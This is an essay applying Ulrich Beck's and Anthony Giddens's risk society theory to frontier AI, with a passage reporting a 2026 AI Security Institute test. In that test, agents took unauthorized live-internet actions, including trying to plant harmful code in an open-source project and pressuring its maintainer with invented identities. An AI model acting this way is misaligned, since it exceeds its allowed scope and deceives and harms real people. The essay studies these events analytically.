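# Risk society and frontier AI: manufactured uncertainty, organized irresponsibility and subpolitics

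## What Beck and Giddens said about danger in modern societies

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) used the term "risk society" for a society occupied with debating, preventing and managing dangers that it has itself produced. He began with radioactivity and with toxins in food, water and air, and later added climate change, financial crises and terrorism. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens came to similar views from a different starting point, and the theory as most people know it comes from both of them. They argued that the gravest dangers of rich, technically advanced countries arise from the success of science and industry. They also argued that ordinary risk calculation and insurance cope badly with such dangers, and that it is hard to find anyone accountable for them, partly because firms and laboratories take many of the decisive steps without a parliamentary vote.

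Risk society theory is an obvious one to apply to the AI systems of the 2020s, because a handful of companies are building a technology that several of them describe as potentially catastrophic. Beck and Giddens were not writing about these systems, so how well the theory fits depends on what each of them claimed, and their claims sometimes differed.

### Wealth and hazards

Beck's book appeared in German as *Risikogesellschaft* in 1986. That April, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and sent fallout across Europe. Beck had conceived the book a few years earlier, as Culver, Egner and colleagues noted in *Revisiting Risk Society* (2011), but the timing greatly helped its reception. It sold about 60,000 copies in five years, which *Considering Risk*, by Burgess, Wardman and Mythen, calls unprecedented for a social science book that is not a textbook. An English translation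 followed in 1992.

Beck (1992), in *Risk Society*, contrasts his approach with the older sociology of class, in which Marx and Weber asked how a society shares out the wealth it produces and makes unequal shares seem legitimate. Beck argues that producing wealth now regularly produces hazards too, which adds a second conflict over who has to live with the hazards, who may ignore them, and who decides that they are tolerable. He names two conditions for this change. Material need must have receded, through rising productivity and the welfare state, and the productive forces must have grown enough to release threats on a previously unknown scale. Need matters because people who are short of food will put up with smoke from the factory that employs them, but once they have enough, the struggle against scarcity no longer excuses the side effects.

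Beck thought that conflict over risk had joined the conflict over wealth, which had not ended. In the book's opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, he dates the start of the transition in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest, but also writes, "We do not yet live in a risk society". Twenty years later, in *Living in the world risk society*, a public lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) said that modern society had become a risk society.

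In the same opening chapter, Beck distinguishes modern hazards from the dangers people have always lived with. Columbus accepted risks, but they were personal, and the word then suggested bravery. Medieval and early industrial cities were filthy, and sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on the fumes before they could drown. People could see and smell those hazards, which came from too little technology, in this case a lack of sewers. The hazards that interest Beck come from industrial overproduction and mostly escape the senses. Nobody can taste a low dose of radiation or a pesticide residue. People learn of their exposure from instruments and the experts who read them, so a dispute about such a danger is from the start a dispute about knowledge.

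Culver and colleagues, a group of scholars, met Beck in Munich in 2010 to question him about the book, and the historians among them were the least convinced that all this was new. Lawrence Culver pointed to the Cold War, when for decades many people expected that nuclear weapons might end civilization on any given day. Governments rehearsed for it in public, and the arsenals were themselves the product of economic and technical success. He thought the Cold War fitted Beck's definitions better than climate change does. Uwe Lübken added that natural and man-made hazards were never clearly separate, since flood losses depend on who has built on the floodplain. These objections weaken Beck's dating and his claim of a new epoch, but they don't refute the mechanism he described, and Culver's example is arguably a good instance of it.

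### Risk and catastrophe

The 2006 lecture centers on a distinction between catastrophe and risk that the earlier book had not drawn so sharply. A catastrophe is an event, while a risk, in Beck's words, "means the anticipation of catastrophe" and exists only until the event happens. When terrorists carry out an attack, the attack is a catastrophe, and the risk is now that of another attack or of the loss of civil liberties that may follow. Because a risk is only anticipated, it needs something to make it visible, such as a model, a chart or a news report. Beck says that without these, risks "are nothing at all".

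This gives Beck an answer to critics who say that Europeans have never been safer and are worrying about luxuries. A colleague at a British conference once told him that the whole thesis had a "German taste" of security and wealth, and that Britain could not afford to be a risk society. A couple of months later, the BSE crisis broke out over a fatal brain disease in British cattle that people feared they could catch from beef. Beck's more serious answer is that the anticipation of destruction forces governments and firms to act, whether or not the world is safer than it used to be. Giddens (1999), in *Risk and Responsibility*, agrees at least that a risk society need not be more dangerous than earlier societies. He observes that life in the Middle Ages was hazardous, but people took the hazards as given, by God or by the world, and had no notion of risk, which arrived with the ambition to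 control the future.

The distinction seems right as sociology, but it does not help a government judge whether its anticipation of a catastrophe is sound. Beck admits that the boundary between rationality and hysteria becomes blurred. At the Munich meeting, the geographer Heike Egner asked him whether we live in a risky world mainly because he had invented the notion of risk society. After some thought, he agreed in part. In his 1986 book, Beck had made the bolder claim that the hazards themselves had grown. One can believe both this and his later claim about anticipation, but they need different evidence. A survey of public fear, for example, would bear only on the later claim.

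Beck then attributes three features to perceptions of global risk, though he clearly means his examples to describe the dangers themselves as well.

De-localization means that neither the causes nor the consequences stay in one place. Beck divides it into three dimensions. In space, climate change crosses national borders. In time, the effects of nuclear waste are so long delayed that nobody can reliably say when they end. In what he calls the social dimension, chains of cause and effect, such as those in a financial crisis, grow so long that nobody can reliably trace a consequence to its cause.

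Incalculability means that nobody can determine the probability and extent of the harm well enough for ordinary risk assessment. Beck attributes it to ignorance that science itself generates and to disagreement over values. His argument is contested, and for AI the dispute has become about whether anyone can estimate the probability of disaster.

Non-compensability means that some harms cannot be made good afterwards. Industrial society tolerated accidents because it could compensate for them, at least with money. If the climate has changed irreversibly, or terrorists already have weapons of mass destruction, then in Beck's phrase "it is too late". He follows the French theorist François Ewald in concluding that precaution takes the place of compensation, so societies try to prevent things whose existence no one has proved. Beck's example is the Iraq War of 2003, which he says was fought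 at least in part to keep such weapons from terrorists, although those who launched it could not know whether terrorists would get them. He does not consider inaction safe either, because a decision to do nothing rests on the same ignorance.

The three features do not always occur together. A financial crisis crosses borders and has causes that are hard to separate, yet states do compensate for many of the losses. It seems best to assess a danger on each feature separately.

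### How success undermines itself

Beck's best illustration is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that came into use around 1930. They were a success by ordinary standards because they replaced coolants that could poison people or catch fire. No one suspected that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out most ultraviolet light, until the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed it in 1974. The harm came from the same chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen, not from negligence or a faulty batch. Because CFCs are so stable, they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere.

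Beck has the loss of ozone and the extra ultraviolet light lead to climate change, but these are largely separate problems. CFCs thin the ozone layer, and they also warm the planet because they trap heat. This correction doesn't weaken his point, since it means CFCs had two effects their inventors didn't suspect instead of one. The response to CFCs is harder to square with his argument. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out, and they largely did so. Chemists found the danger that chemistry had produced, and fairly conventional diplomacy between states dealt with it, so evidently a danger nobody suspected can sometimes be managed.

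Beck calls this general pattern reflexive modernization, the process in which the successes of modern institutions have side effects that undermine those same institutions. The preface to *Risk Society* explains it by analogy. In the nineteenth century, modernization dissolved feudal society and produced industrial society. Now it is dissolving industrial society, and there is no old order left to blame or conquer. This happens without a revolution or an election, "via the back stairs of side effects". Science is one of Beck's examples. Industrial society institutionalized doubt about nature but shielded the foundations and consequences of scientific work from it. As science advances, people apply the same methodical doubt to science itself, which weakens its authority. The family is another example. Industrial society relied on women doing unpaid work at home, but its demand for labor and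 education drew them away from that work.

In the 2006 version, Beck emphasizes the institutions that are supposed to keep people safe. Science, the state, business and the military move "from trustee to suspect". When a ministry promises safety and a scare or an accident breaks that promise, the public demands more security from the same institutions it has begun to distrust. They cannot refuse, so they promise again. Beck insists that this is a victory of modernity and not a crisis in the usual sense, meaning that it occurs when the institutions are working as intended. In *World at Risk*, he sets risk society beside two other parts of the theory. These are individualization, in which people have to direct their own lives as class and tradition lose influence, and cosmopolitanization, in which global dangers push people to deal with one another across borders.

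Beck used "reflexive" to mean something closer to a reflex, though many readers have taken it to mean that a society reflects on what it is doing. In *Reflexive Modernization* (1994), which he wrote with Giddens and the sociologist Scott Lash, he called this a "fundamental misunderstanding" and said the word primarily implies self-confrontation rather than reflection, as quoted in a review on the Chinese public-law site 公法评论. A society can undermine itself without anyone noticing. In the CFC case, this happened without reflection from about 1930 to 1974. Reflection began with Rowland and Molina, and it might have begun much later or never.

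Beck himself invited the confusion between reflexivity and reflection. The opening chapter of his 1986 book describes modernization as "becoming its own theme", which sounds like reflection. Lash and his fellow sociologist Brian Wynne, in their introduction to the English edition, also use "reflexive" for a kind of learning, and their example shows how reflection can fail to happen even when everyone is looking at the problem. British farm workers complained that herbicides were making them ill. The government asked its Pesticides Advisory Committee, made up largely of toxicologists, who read the laboratory literature and found no risk. When pressed again, the committee repeated its finding but added that people had to make and use the chemicals under the correct conditions. The workers knew that labels came off, protective clothing was inadequate, and farmers sprayed in the wrong weather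 because the work had to get done. The committee's finding depended on an assumption about farms that the workers could have corrected, but it had dismissed their evidence as anecdote.

It helps to keep the two senses apart because testing whether side effects are undermining an institution means studying the institution and the hazard, while testing whether anyone has noticed and changed course means studying politics and organization. The dictionary entry *reflexive modernization* reports the criticism that the concept is so abstract that it lacks an empirical foundation. This criticism has force against the broad claim that one modernity is giving way to another, and Beck says in his preface that the book does not proceed as empirical social research. The narrower claim about side effects is easier to test because it can be examined one technology at a time.

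### Where Giddens differs

Giddens, who directed the London School of Economics from 1997, developed his ideas largely independently of Beck. Lash and Wynne, who thought the parallel between the two men's ideas remarkable, trace Beck's theory to his work on particular institutions. They trace Giddens's to general social theory, especially his interest in what gives people a basic sense of security in the world, and this background shapes what he emphasizes.

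Giddens emphasizes trust. Modern people constantly depend on expert systems, which are bodies of technical knowledge, and the organizations that apply them, that a layperson cannot check. Giddens argues that in the early industrial period science worked rather like a tradition. Most people respected it and took their opinions from experts much as earlier generations had taken them from priests. That deference ends when experts disagree in public and revise their advice every few years. His example is red wine, which researchers first considered harmful and then, in moderation, beneficial; he wonders what they will say tomorrow. People must still decide what to drink, so they become more willing to argue with experts. *Risk and Trust* (Szerszynski 1999) finds in both Beck and Giddens the view that authorities must now actively earn trust. Beck is gloomier about this than Giddens. He thinks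 individuals cannot trust the experts but have nowhere else to turn, so they are left to decide alone. Giddens thinks the new relation between the public and experts could become a real dialogue if politics gave it an institutional form.

The other emphasis is that risk has a good side. Giddens traces the word to Western explorers sailing into unknown waters, and he keeps something of that sense throughout. People admire those who take risks successfully, in business or on a mountain, and in financial markets risk is what he calls an "energising principle". He remarks that Beck's *Risk Society* and Peter Bernstein's *Against the Gods*, a well-known book that stands for the literature on financial risk, never mention each other, and he takes this as a sign that scholars of danger and scholars of enterprise are studying halves of one subject. He accordingly has reservations about the precautionary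 principle, the rule that authorities should act against a possible harm before the science is settled. No one can weigh the benefits and dangers of an innovation with any confidence beforehand, he argues, so a society may quite often need to be bold. (Like Beck, he thinks the main dangers are now ones that human knowledge has created, which he calls manufactured risk, as opposed to external risks such as bad harvests.)

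Giddens's version of reflexive modernization is also milder than Beck's. It means coming to terms with the limits and contradictions of the modern order, which is much closer to reflection than to reflex. A follower of Beck will first ask what unnoticed effects a new technology is having, and will distrust the institutions that vouch for it. A follower of Giddens will ask what society gives up by refusing the technology, and whether the experts have earned the confidence they are asking for. Applied to AI, Beck's approach is likely to raise more worries, and Giddens's is harder to turn into a case for stopping.

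### Beck on artificial intelligence, and the frontier today

Beck mentions artificial intelligence about halfway through the 2006 lecture, just after calling BSE "only the beginning". He says we are opening a Pandora's box by developing genetic technology, nanotechnology and robotics. He adds that people are now combining genetic modification, communications technology and artificial intelligence, and that these technologies undermine the state's monopoly on the use of force and open the door to an "individualization of war", unless governments soon take effective measures at a global level.

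Beck mentions AI only as one item in a list, and in the next paragraph he sums up his theory in general terms. The danger he has in mind is private violence, in which small groups or individuals acquire destructive power that only states used to have. This belongs with terrorism, which he treats as intentional catastrophe and separates from the ecological and financial side effects on which he built the theory. The misuse of AI by individuals is now a standard concern. But Beck did not apply the idea of reflexive modernization to AI, or ask whether the companies developing it might come to resemble the chemical and nuclear industries he wrote about in 1986, so anyone who calls AI a case of risk society is extending his argument.

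The extension applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single such model can answer questions, write software, interpret images and operate other programs. Few companies can afford the chips and electricity needed to build one. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their main foreign competitors are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The developers do most of the safety testing themselves, and several publish a frontier safety framework, a company's own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Outside groups examine some models, generally on terms agreed with the developer. One such group is METR, an American nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading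 models for the government, and the United States set up a counterpart within its Department of Commerce. The European Commission's AI Office oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act.

By late 2026 the leading models can write and test substantial software, work for hours without a person directing each step, solve some problems in research mathematics, and find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Their developers also use them to help build the next models. The models remain uneven, and one that manages something very hard may fail at something that looks easy. This is partly because engineers train a large neural network on enormous amounts of data and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than programming each ability.

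## Manufactured uncertainty: dangers that come from our own knowledge and decisions

Developers sometimes discover what an AI model can do only when people are already using it. Any dangers this creates come from human knowledge and decisions, and past experience gives little guidance about them. Beck usually called such dangers "manufactured uncertainty". Giddens used both that term and "manufactured risk", and the two are interchangeable for most purposes.

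### Beck's definition and Giddens's

In *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties*, Beck sorts hazards into threats, risks and manufactured uncertainties. Threats, such as natural disasters, come from outside, and people can attribute them to God or nature. Risks in the strict sense are uncertainties that actuaries can quantify, so insurance and money can cover the loss. Beck gives manufactured uncertainties five features: they depend on human decisions, society itself creates them, they are "immanent to society" (so nobody can blame them on an outside force), they are collectively imposed, and individuals therefore cannot avoid them.

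The names are confusing, because this scheme doesn't classify the main problem of a risk society as risk. Beck explains in The Hedgehog Review's *What is “risk society” and how did it emerge?* that "risk" sometimes refers to a world in which everything is measurable and sometimes to uncertainties that nobody can quantify, and that "risk society" uses the second sense.

Beck also claims that conflict now arises over manufactured uncertainties and no longer over natural disasters. This seems overstated. In his 2006 lecture, he describes how Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, led to a worldwide discussion of how much a government should do for its citizens. He could reply that people were arguing about levees and relief, which depend on human decisions, and not about the hurricane itself. But then almost every natural disaster is partly manufactured, and his categories are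 more useful for distinguishing aspects of an event than for classifying whole events.

Giddens starts from insurance. He describes external risk as striking individuals unexpectedly, but often enough across a population that an actuary can predict it fairly well. Private insurers and the welfare state both relied on this regularity, and the welfare state treated sickness, disability and unemployment as "accidents of fate". Manufactured risk comes from the progress of human development, especially in science and technology, and creates situations with which people have very little historical experience. They often don't know what the risks are, let alone how probable they are. Lecturing in 1998, Giddens dated the change to some point in the previous fifty years, when people began to worry less about what nature could do to them and more about what they had done to nature.

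The two definitions agree on the gravest dangers that people attribute to AI but differ on borderline cases. Giddens's definition depends on where a risk comes from and how little experience people have of it, so it also covers private life. Under his definition, people face manufactured risk when they decide what to eat or whether to marry, now that tradition no longer settles the matter. Beck's last two features exclude most such cases, because the individual has a choice. Bad diet advice from a chatbot would count under Giddens's definition but probably not under Beck's.

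### Doubt, danger and missing data

Manufactured uncertainty in Beck's sense arises where good evidence does not exist yet, and nobody need be lying. It is easily confused with the doubt that an industry spreads on purpose when the evidence against it is good. The American epidemiologist David Michaels, who later headed the federal workplace safety agency, described how makers of tobacco, asbestos and other products paid for research that would keep a known hazard looking unproven. He called this "manufacturing uncertainty". The title of his 2008 book, *Doubt Is Their Product*, echoes a tobacco company's memo of 1969. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces a small group of scientists who helped defend tobacco and went on to dispute the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

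One of Giddens's examples shows how a hazard can pass from the first condition to the second. He says that doctors encouraged smoking as a means of relaxation until thirty or so years before his lecture, and that no one knew about the "time bomb". This is roughly right for 1930 but badly wrong for the 1960s, because large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that it caused the disease in men. By then, the tobacco industry had created much of the public's remaining uncertainty. Likewise, anyone who accuses an AI company of manufacturing doubt needs evidence of what the company knew and hid, which is a separate question from whether anyone could have known.

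The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished risk from danger differently than Beck did. In *Risk: A Sociological Theory*, published in German in 1991, a possible loss is a risk to people who attribute it to their own decision, and a danger to people who attribute it to something outside their control. An accident at a chemical plant can therefore be a risk to the company that opened it and a danger to the family next door. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that fits this distinction, although the paper uses it to discuss trust. A health insurer uses a scoring system to estimate people's future illnesses, then raises their premiums or declines to cover them based on the scores. The insurer risks some money if the scores are poor. An applicant may be left without insurance by a decision she had no part in, and Paaßen and colleagues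 argue that she may have good reason to distrust the system even if independent agencies have certified it.

Beck distinguishes risk from danger by the origin of the hazard, while Luhmann distinguishes them by a person's position relative to a decision. In *World at Risk*, Beck defines danger as what nature causes and risk as what humans cause, so for him the family next door faces a risk too. But he also writes that risk produces "a radical asymmetry" between those who take risks and profit from them and those who suffer the side effects without having had a say. In Luhmann's terms, a manufactured uncertainty will usually be a risk to a few people and a danger to many.

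Some gaps in knowledge close as data accumulates. An insurer that covers a new model of car has no claims history for it, but will have one in a few years, because the car stays the same and the roads change slowly. Giddens thinks manufactured uncertainty is different because science and technology create as many uncertainties as they dispel, so further science does not simply remove it. The effects may also be too diffuse to count. Ten years after Chernobyl, by his account, nobody knew whether the fallout had affected hundreds of people or millions.

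A plainer obstacle with frontier AI is that developers keep replacing the models being studied. Data on one model are only loosely relevant to its successor if the successor has new capabilities. Even so, a lot of what people don't know about AI is ordinary ignorance. A hospital could find out how often a given model misreads X-rays by testing it on a few thousand of them.

### Frontier AI and the five features

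Frontier AI easily meets Beck's first two criteria, dependence on decisions and origin in society. A company decides to buy the chips, start the training run and release the model. These are still decisions, even though competition may make the company feel that it has little choice.

AI can also turn what used to be chance into a decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Risk in Design* (Luusua and Ylipulli, 2020), which draws on Beck, discusses a proposal that engineers should give self-driving cars a rule in advance for whom to sacrifice in an unavoidable collision. Luusua and Ylipulli argue that if engineers did so, nobody could call such a death an accident any more, because somebody would have decided on it. This goes a little far, since carmakers already choose how much protection to give pedestrians and people still call the crashes accidents. But it seems right that the more an engineer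 can specify beforehand, the less anyone can blame on bad luck.

Luusua and Ylipulli also suggest why societies keep producing such hazards. They propose thinking of technology as the attempt to reduce risk by means other than magic, and they observe that wanting to reduce one risk leads people to build things that pose another. They were writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, which air travel had helped to spread. The definition leaves out a lot, since people also build things for profit or amusement, but it is a fairly good description of AI companies that say they are building the technology to make it safe.

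Beck's third feature, that nobody can blame the hazard on an outside force, is harder to apply to AI because people can blame the machine. In *Generative AI as a tool and as a social actor*, Saponaro (2026) argues that Beck's conception of risk is too centered on humans, who produce, suffer and interpret risks in Beck's theory. He argues that generative AI introduces a "post-human risk". A user's instructions, however detailed, never fix the output word for word, so the text is partly the user's work and partly the system's. He adds that people treat chatbots as social partners and may take their output for a real opinion, which tends to reinforce whatever views were common in the training text. He is concerned with offensive content, prejudice and conformity, and says little about catastrophe.

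His argument shows that the link between a human decision and a model's output is loose, but not that the hazard comes from outside society. A reactor core also does things its operators did not choose, and Beck still treated nuclear hazards as products of human decisions. People selected the training data and connected the model to its users, so the hazard is still of human making, though the loose link will make it harder to say which of them is to blame.

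Only some AI dangers are both collectively imposed and individually unavoidable. Someone who distrusts chatbots can decline to use them, just as someone worried about BSE could give up beef. Declining does not protect anyone from a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, a pathogen that somebody designs with a model's help, or a future system that escapes human control. A danger can also be collectively imposed without being individually unavoidable, although Beck writes as though the second feature follows from the first. A contaminated water supply reaches every home in a city, but a household with some money can buy a filter. The catastrophic dangers of AI have both features, while the everyday harms of chatbots often have neither. AI as a whole is therefore not a manufactured uncertainty in Beck's full sense, although some of its dangers are.

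### Foreseen and accepted

The five features don't cover what decision-makers know or intend, but Beck addresses this in *World at Risk*. There he describes manufactured uncertainties as "unintended side effects" of technological and economic development, such as the damage done by CFCs. His other type is the intentional catastrophe of terrorism, in which terrorists exploit the vulnerability of an open society.

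The companies that build frontier AI fit neither type, because they warn of a grave danger in advance and keep building. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people, as potentially catastrophic. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document on how its model Claude should behave, which calls AI possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and the company's decision to build it a "calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who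 care about safety among the leaders. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for the whole industry to coordinate on its pace.

Beck's model suggests that people responsible for a risk will play it down. In his lecture, he describes politicians who, when attacked for tolerating a risk, swim in a river or feed their own children beef to show the public that there is no danger. The nuclear industry did not promote its reactors by warning that they might end civilization.

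Some critics think the warnings are themselves a form of promotion, since a product that could end the world must be powerful, or that they distract from harms already taking place. These critics may be partly right, though it is hard for an outsider to tell. Giddens points out that people who take a risk seriously have to make a fuss about it, and if the danger then turns out to be small, others accuse them of scaremongering, even when the fuss is what kept the danger small. His example is public campaigns about AIDS. Authorities who play a risk down are accused of a cover-up if they are wrong, and nobody can know beforehand which mistake they are making. An AI company's position is somewhat different because it makes the thing it is warning about, so it can do more to reduce the danger than raise the alarm.

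There is a good case for treating danger that people foresee and accept as a third type. Lawyers have long had a place for it. Criminal law in England and America calls people reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk with the safety of others, and this is neither intention nor accident. (Whether the risk from AI is justified is exactly what people disagree about, so the comparison does not settle whether the companies are reckless.)

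This type is not new in technology either. In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a fast breeder reactor under construction at Kalkar. It held that the law could not exclude every conceivable accident, and that all citizens had to bear the remaining uncertainty because they could not escape it. So nuclear power, one of Beck's main examples, was never purely a matter of unforeseen side effects. Frontier AI is unusual because the developers themselves describe such a grave danger and have mostly accepted it on their own authority, whereas the Kalkar reactor was at least subject to a statute and a court.

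Developers might object to the word "accepted". Anthropic argues that the danger is coming whether or not it builds the technology, and that its presence makes the danger smaller. Luusua and Ylipulli anticipated a version of this argument in 2020, observing that to someone concerned with national security, domination by our own technology may seem a lesser risk than domination by other people. The argument may be correct, but every company can make it about the others, and if all of them act on it, they jointly bring about what each regards as inevitable. Even a company with a good reason for accepting the danger has still accepted it.

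There is also a case for keeping Beck's original model, because developers foresee only a general class of danger. Luusua and Ylipulli placed general AI, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, among the "known unknowns". People knew that it might come to control them but could not say how likely this was. Luusua and Ylipulli wrote in 2020 that general AI did not exist and that nobody could study it empirically. They also described a field split between alarmed philosophers and engineers who thought the alarm preposterous.

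Both points are now out of date. Testers can examine models that handle a very wide range of tasks, and some of the most prominent warnings come from the engineers' employers. But the tests still produce surprises. A developer may be confident that its models will sometimes do dangerous things without knowing which ones. A particular failure can then be a side effect in Beck's sense, even though the company accepted failures of that general kind when it decided to build the models.

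It seems best to apply the two descriptions to different things. Companies foresaw and accepted danger when they decided to build, while many of the particular failures are side effects. This matters because testing and monitoring can reveal side effects, but not whether a company was entitled to accept a danger on behalf of people it had not asked.

### A safety test that produced a hazard

Beck thought that the institutions that manage risk could also create it. Saponaro gives a mild example. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT's use for crime and for some sexual and violent material that is legal for adults, and users responded by devising ways around the restrictions. Saponaro considers this a new form of deviance that the restrictions generated. That is partly true by definition, since users could not break these rules before they existed, and some users presumably wanted help with crime anyway.

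A test that the British government ran in July 2026 is a better example. The AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly measures how well models can break into computer systems, to find dangerous abilities before the public has access to them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that, while comparing two simulated networks, staff ran seven models on them as agents, which worked through many steps on their own, in 122 runs. Staff had deliberately given the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most that the models could do.

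Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was involved in 43 runs, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in 35, took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

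AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI says some of the actions had limited effects in contained circumstances, and that it has found no resulting real-world harm. It published its account on August 4. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described it as one of a growing number of such disclosures. Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

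The hazard came from an attempt to measure a hazard, under conditions that AISI describes as common practice. No outside attacker or natural force was involved. The reactor at Chernobyl also exploded during a safety test, though the two events are not comparable in scale. Operators there were checking whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps.

Some of what went wrong at AISI was ordinary error that can be explained without Beck's theory. In a number of runs, a faulty task description led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no monitoring was designed to follow the runs as they happened. More careful preparation would have prevented much of this. But in some runs the agent went beyond the intended scope even though it had the instructions it needed, and AISI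 says it did not anticipate the extent or severity of what it found.

AISI's account of internet access fits the theory more closely. Its staff had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and they did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. Their experience was with weaker models. Beck made much the same point in his lecture when he said that past experience encourages people to anticipate the wrong kind of risk.

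AISI now plans finer controls on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. These measures should help, but the more tightly testers restrict an agent, the less they learn about what it would do without those restrictions. AISI wants to keep its tests realistic, so some of the hazard will presumably remain.

The coverage shows how readily people treat the machine as the outside force that Beck said was missing. A headline such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* leaves out the testers. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, applies the term "genie behavior" to this incident, and a genie in the stories is at least carrying out somebody's wish. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote instead that it was the institute "who accidentally attacked other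 companies". His version is closer to Beck's third feature because it includes the human decision.

Intention is the most puzzling part of the case. Nobody at AISI, Anthropic or OpenAI set out to deceive a real maintainer, so the attempt was a side effect for every human involved in the test. But the agent pursued its task through a series of steps that would count as fraud if a person took them, which makes the attempt unlike a leak or a meltdown. Beck associated the deliberate exploitation of an open society with terrorists and thought the concept of an accident did not apply to it, but no human intended the exploitation in this case.

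AISI cannot yet say how far the model distinguished real people from characters in a test, and describes its analysis so far as mixed. Saponaro's complaint that Beck is too centered on humans has some force here, because Beck's side effects and intentional catastrophes both assume that only people carry out plans. AISI urges caution about a small number of events under very specific conditions. Although there are too few to establish how common such behavior is, they show that Beck's two types do not cover every case.

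## Incalculability: whether AI catastrophe can be given a probability

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers cannot count them as AISI could count the runs in which its agents misbehaved. Estimates of the probability of one differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Beck would probably have expected this. He held that the consequences of the most serious modern hazards cannot be calculated even in principle.

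### Beck's argument and its roots

Ordinary risk assessment multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. If one house in 1,000 burns down each year and a house costs $300,000 to rebuild, the expected loss is $300 per house per year. The assessor needs a record of comparable houses to estimate the probability and a limit on the damage to estimate the size. House fires satisfy both conditions. They are common, and each one destroys a house or at worst a street, ends within a day or so, and usually has a cause that investigators can find.

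Beck argues that the new hazards satisfy neither condition. They are too new to have a record of comparable cases, and because they are de-localized, their damage has no clear limit in space, time or lines of causation. Once the possible destruction threatens everyone, Beck says, calculation from experience no longer works. People then have to consider all sorts of improbable scenarios and add "imagination, suspicion, fiction, fear" to what they know from science.

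Beck also has an objection that would hold even if the risk could be calculated. In 1986 he criticized expert assessment as "mathematicized morality", because multiplying probability by harm hides judgments about whose losses matter and who may impose them. But this objection applies to calculable hazards too. People still argue about speed limits even though governments can predict next year's road deaths fairly well.

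Beck credits the distinction between calculable and incalculable chances to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight argued that "risk" should refer only to chances that people can measure, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike one another to form a group. Keynes drew a similar line in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 1937. He wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead.

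Keynes's examples are mostly ordinary, which is awkward for Beck. The price of copper threatens nobody's existence and has a long statistical record. If Keynes was right, incalculability is not peculiar to the hazards of a risk society, and a record of past cases is not always enough, because the conditions that produced it may change. (Beck's quotation leaves out Keynes's most dramatic example, the prospect of a European war.) Keynes added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. Beck (2011) writes in *Living in and coping with world risk society* that economists ignored Keynes's warning, and that their denial of ignorance helped to cause the global financial crisis.

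### The estimates that exist

Several groups have still asked people to estimate the probability. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey drew 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the people it contacted. One question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16%.

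AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. Taken literally, this makes little sense, since an outcome with one particular cause cannot be more probable than the same outcome from any cause. Different people answered the two questions, so chance might explain the gap, but the previous year's survey had shown the same pattern, so the wording of a question seems to be able to double the median answer.

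The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, tried a more demanding method in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. For several months they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded, but few changed their minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the results for extinction caused by AI before 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% at the 25th percentile to 12% at the 75th. The superforecasters' 75th percentile was only 1%, and their 25th was too close to zero to read off the graph. The AI experts' 75th percentile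 was therefore at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th.

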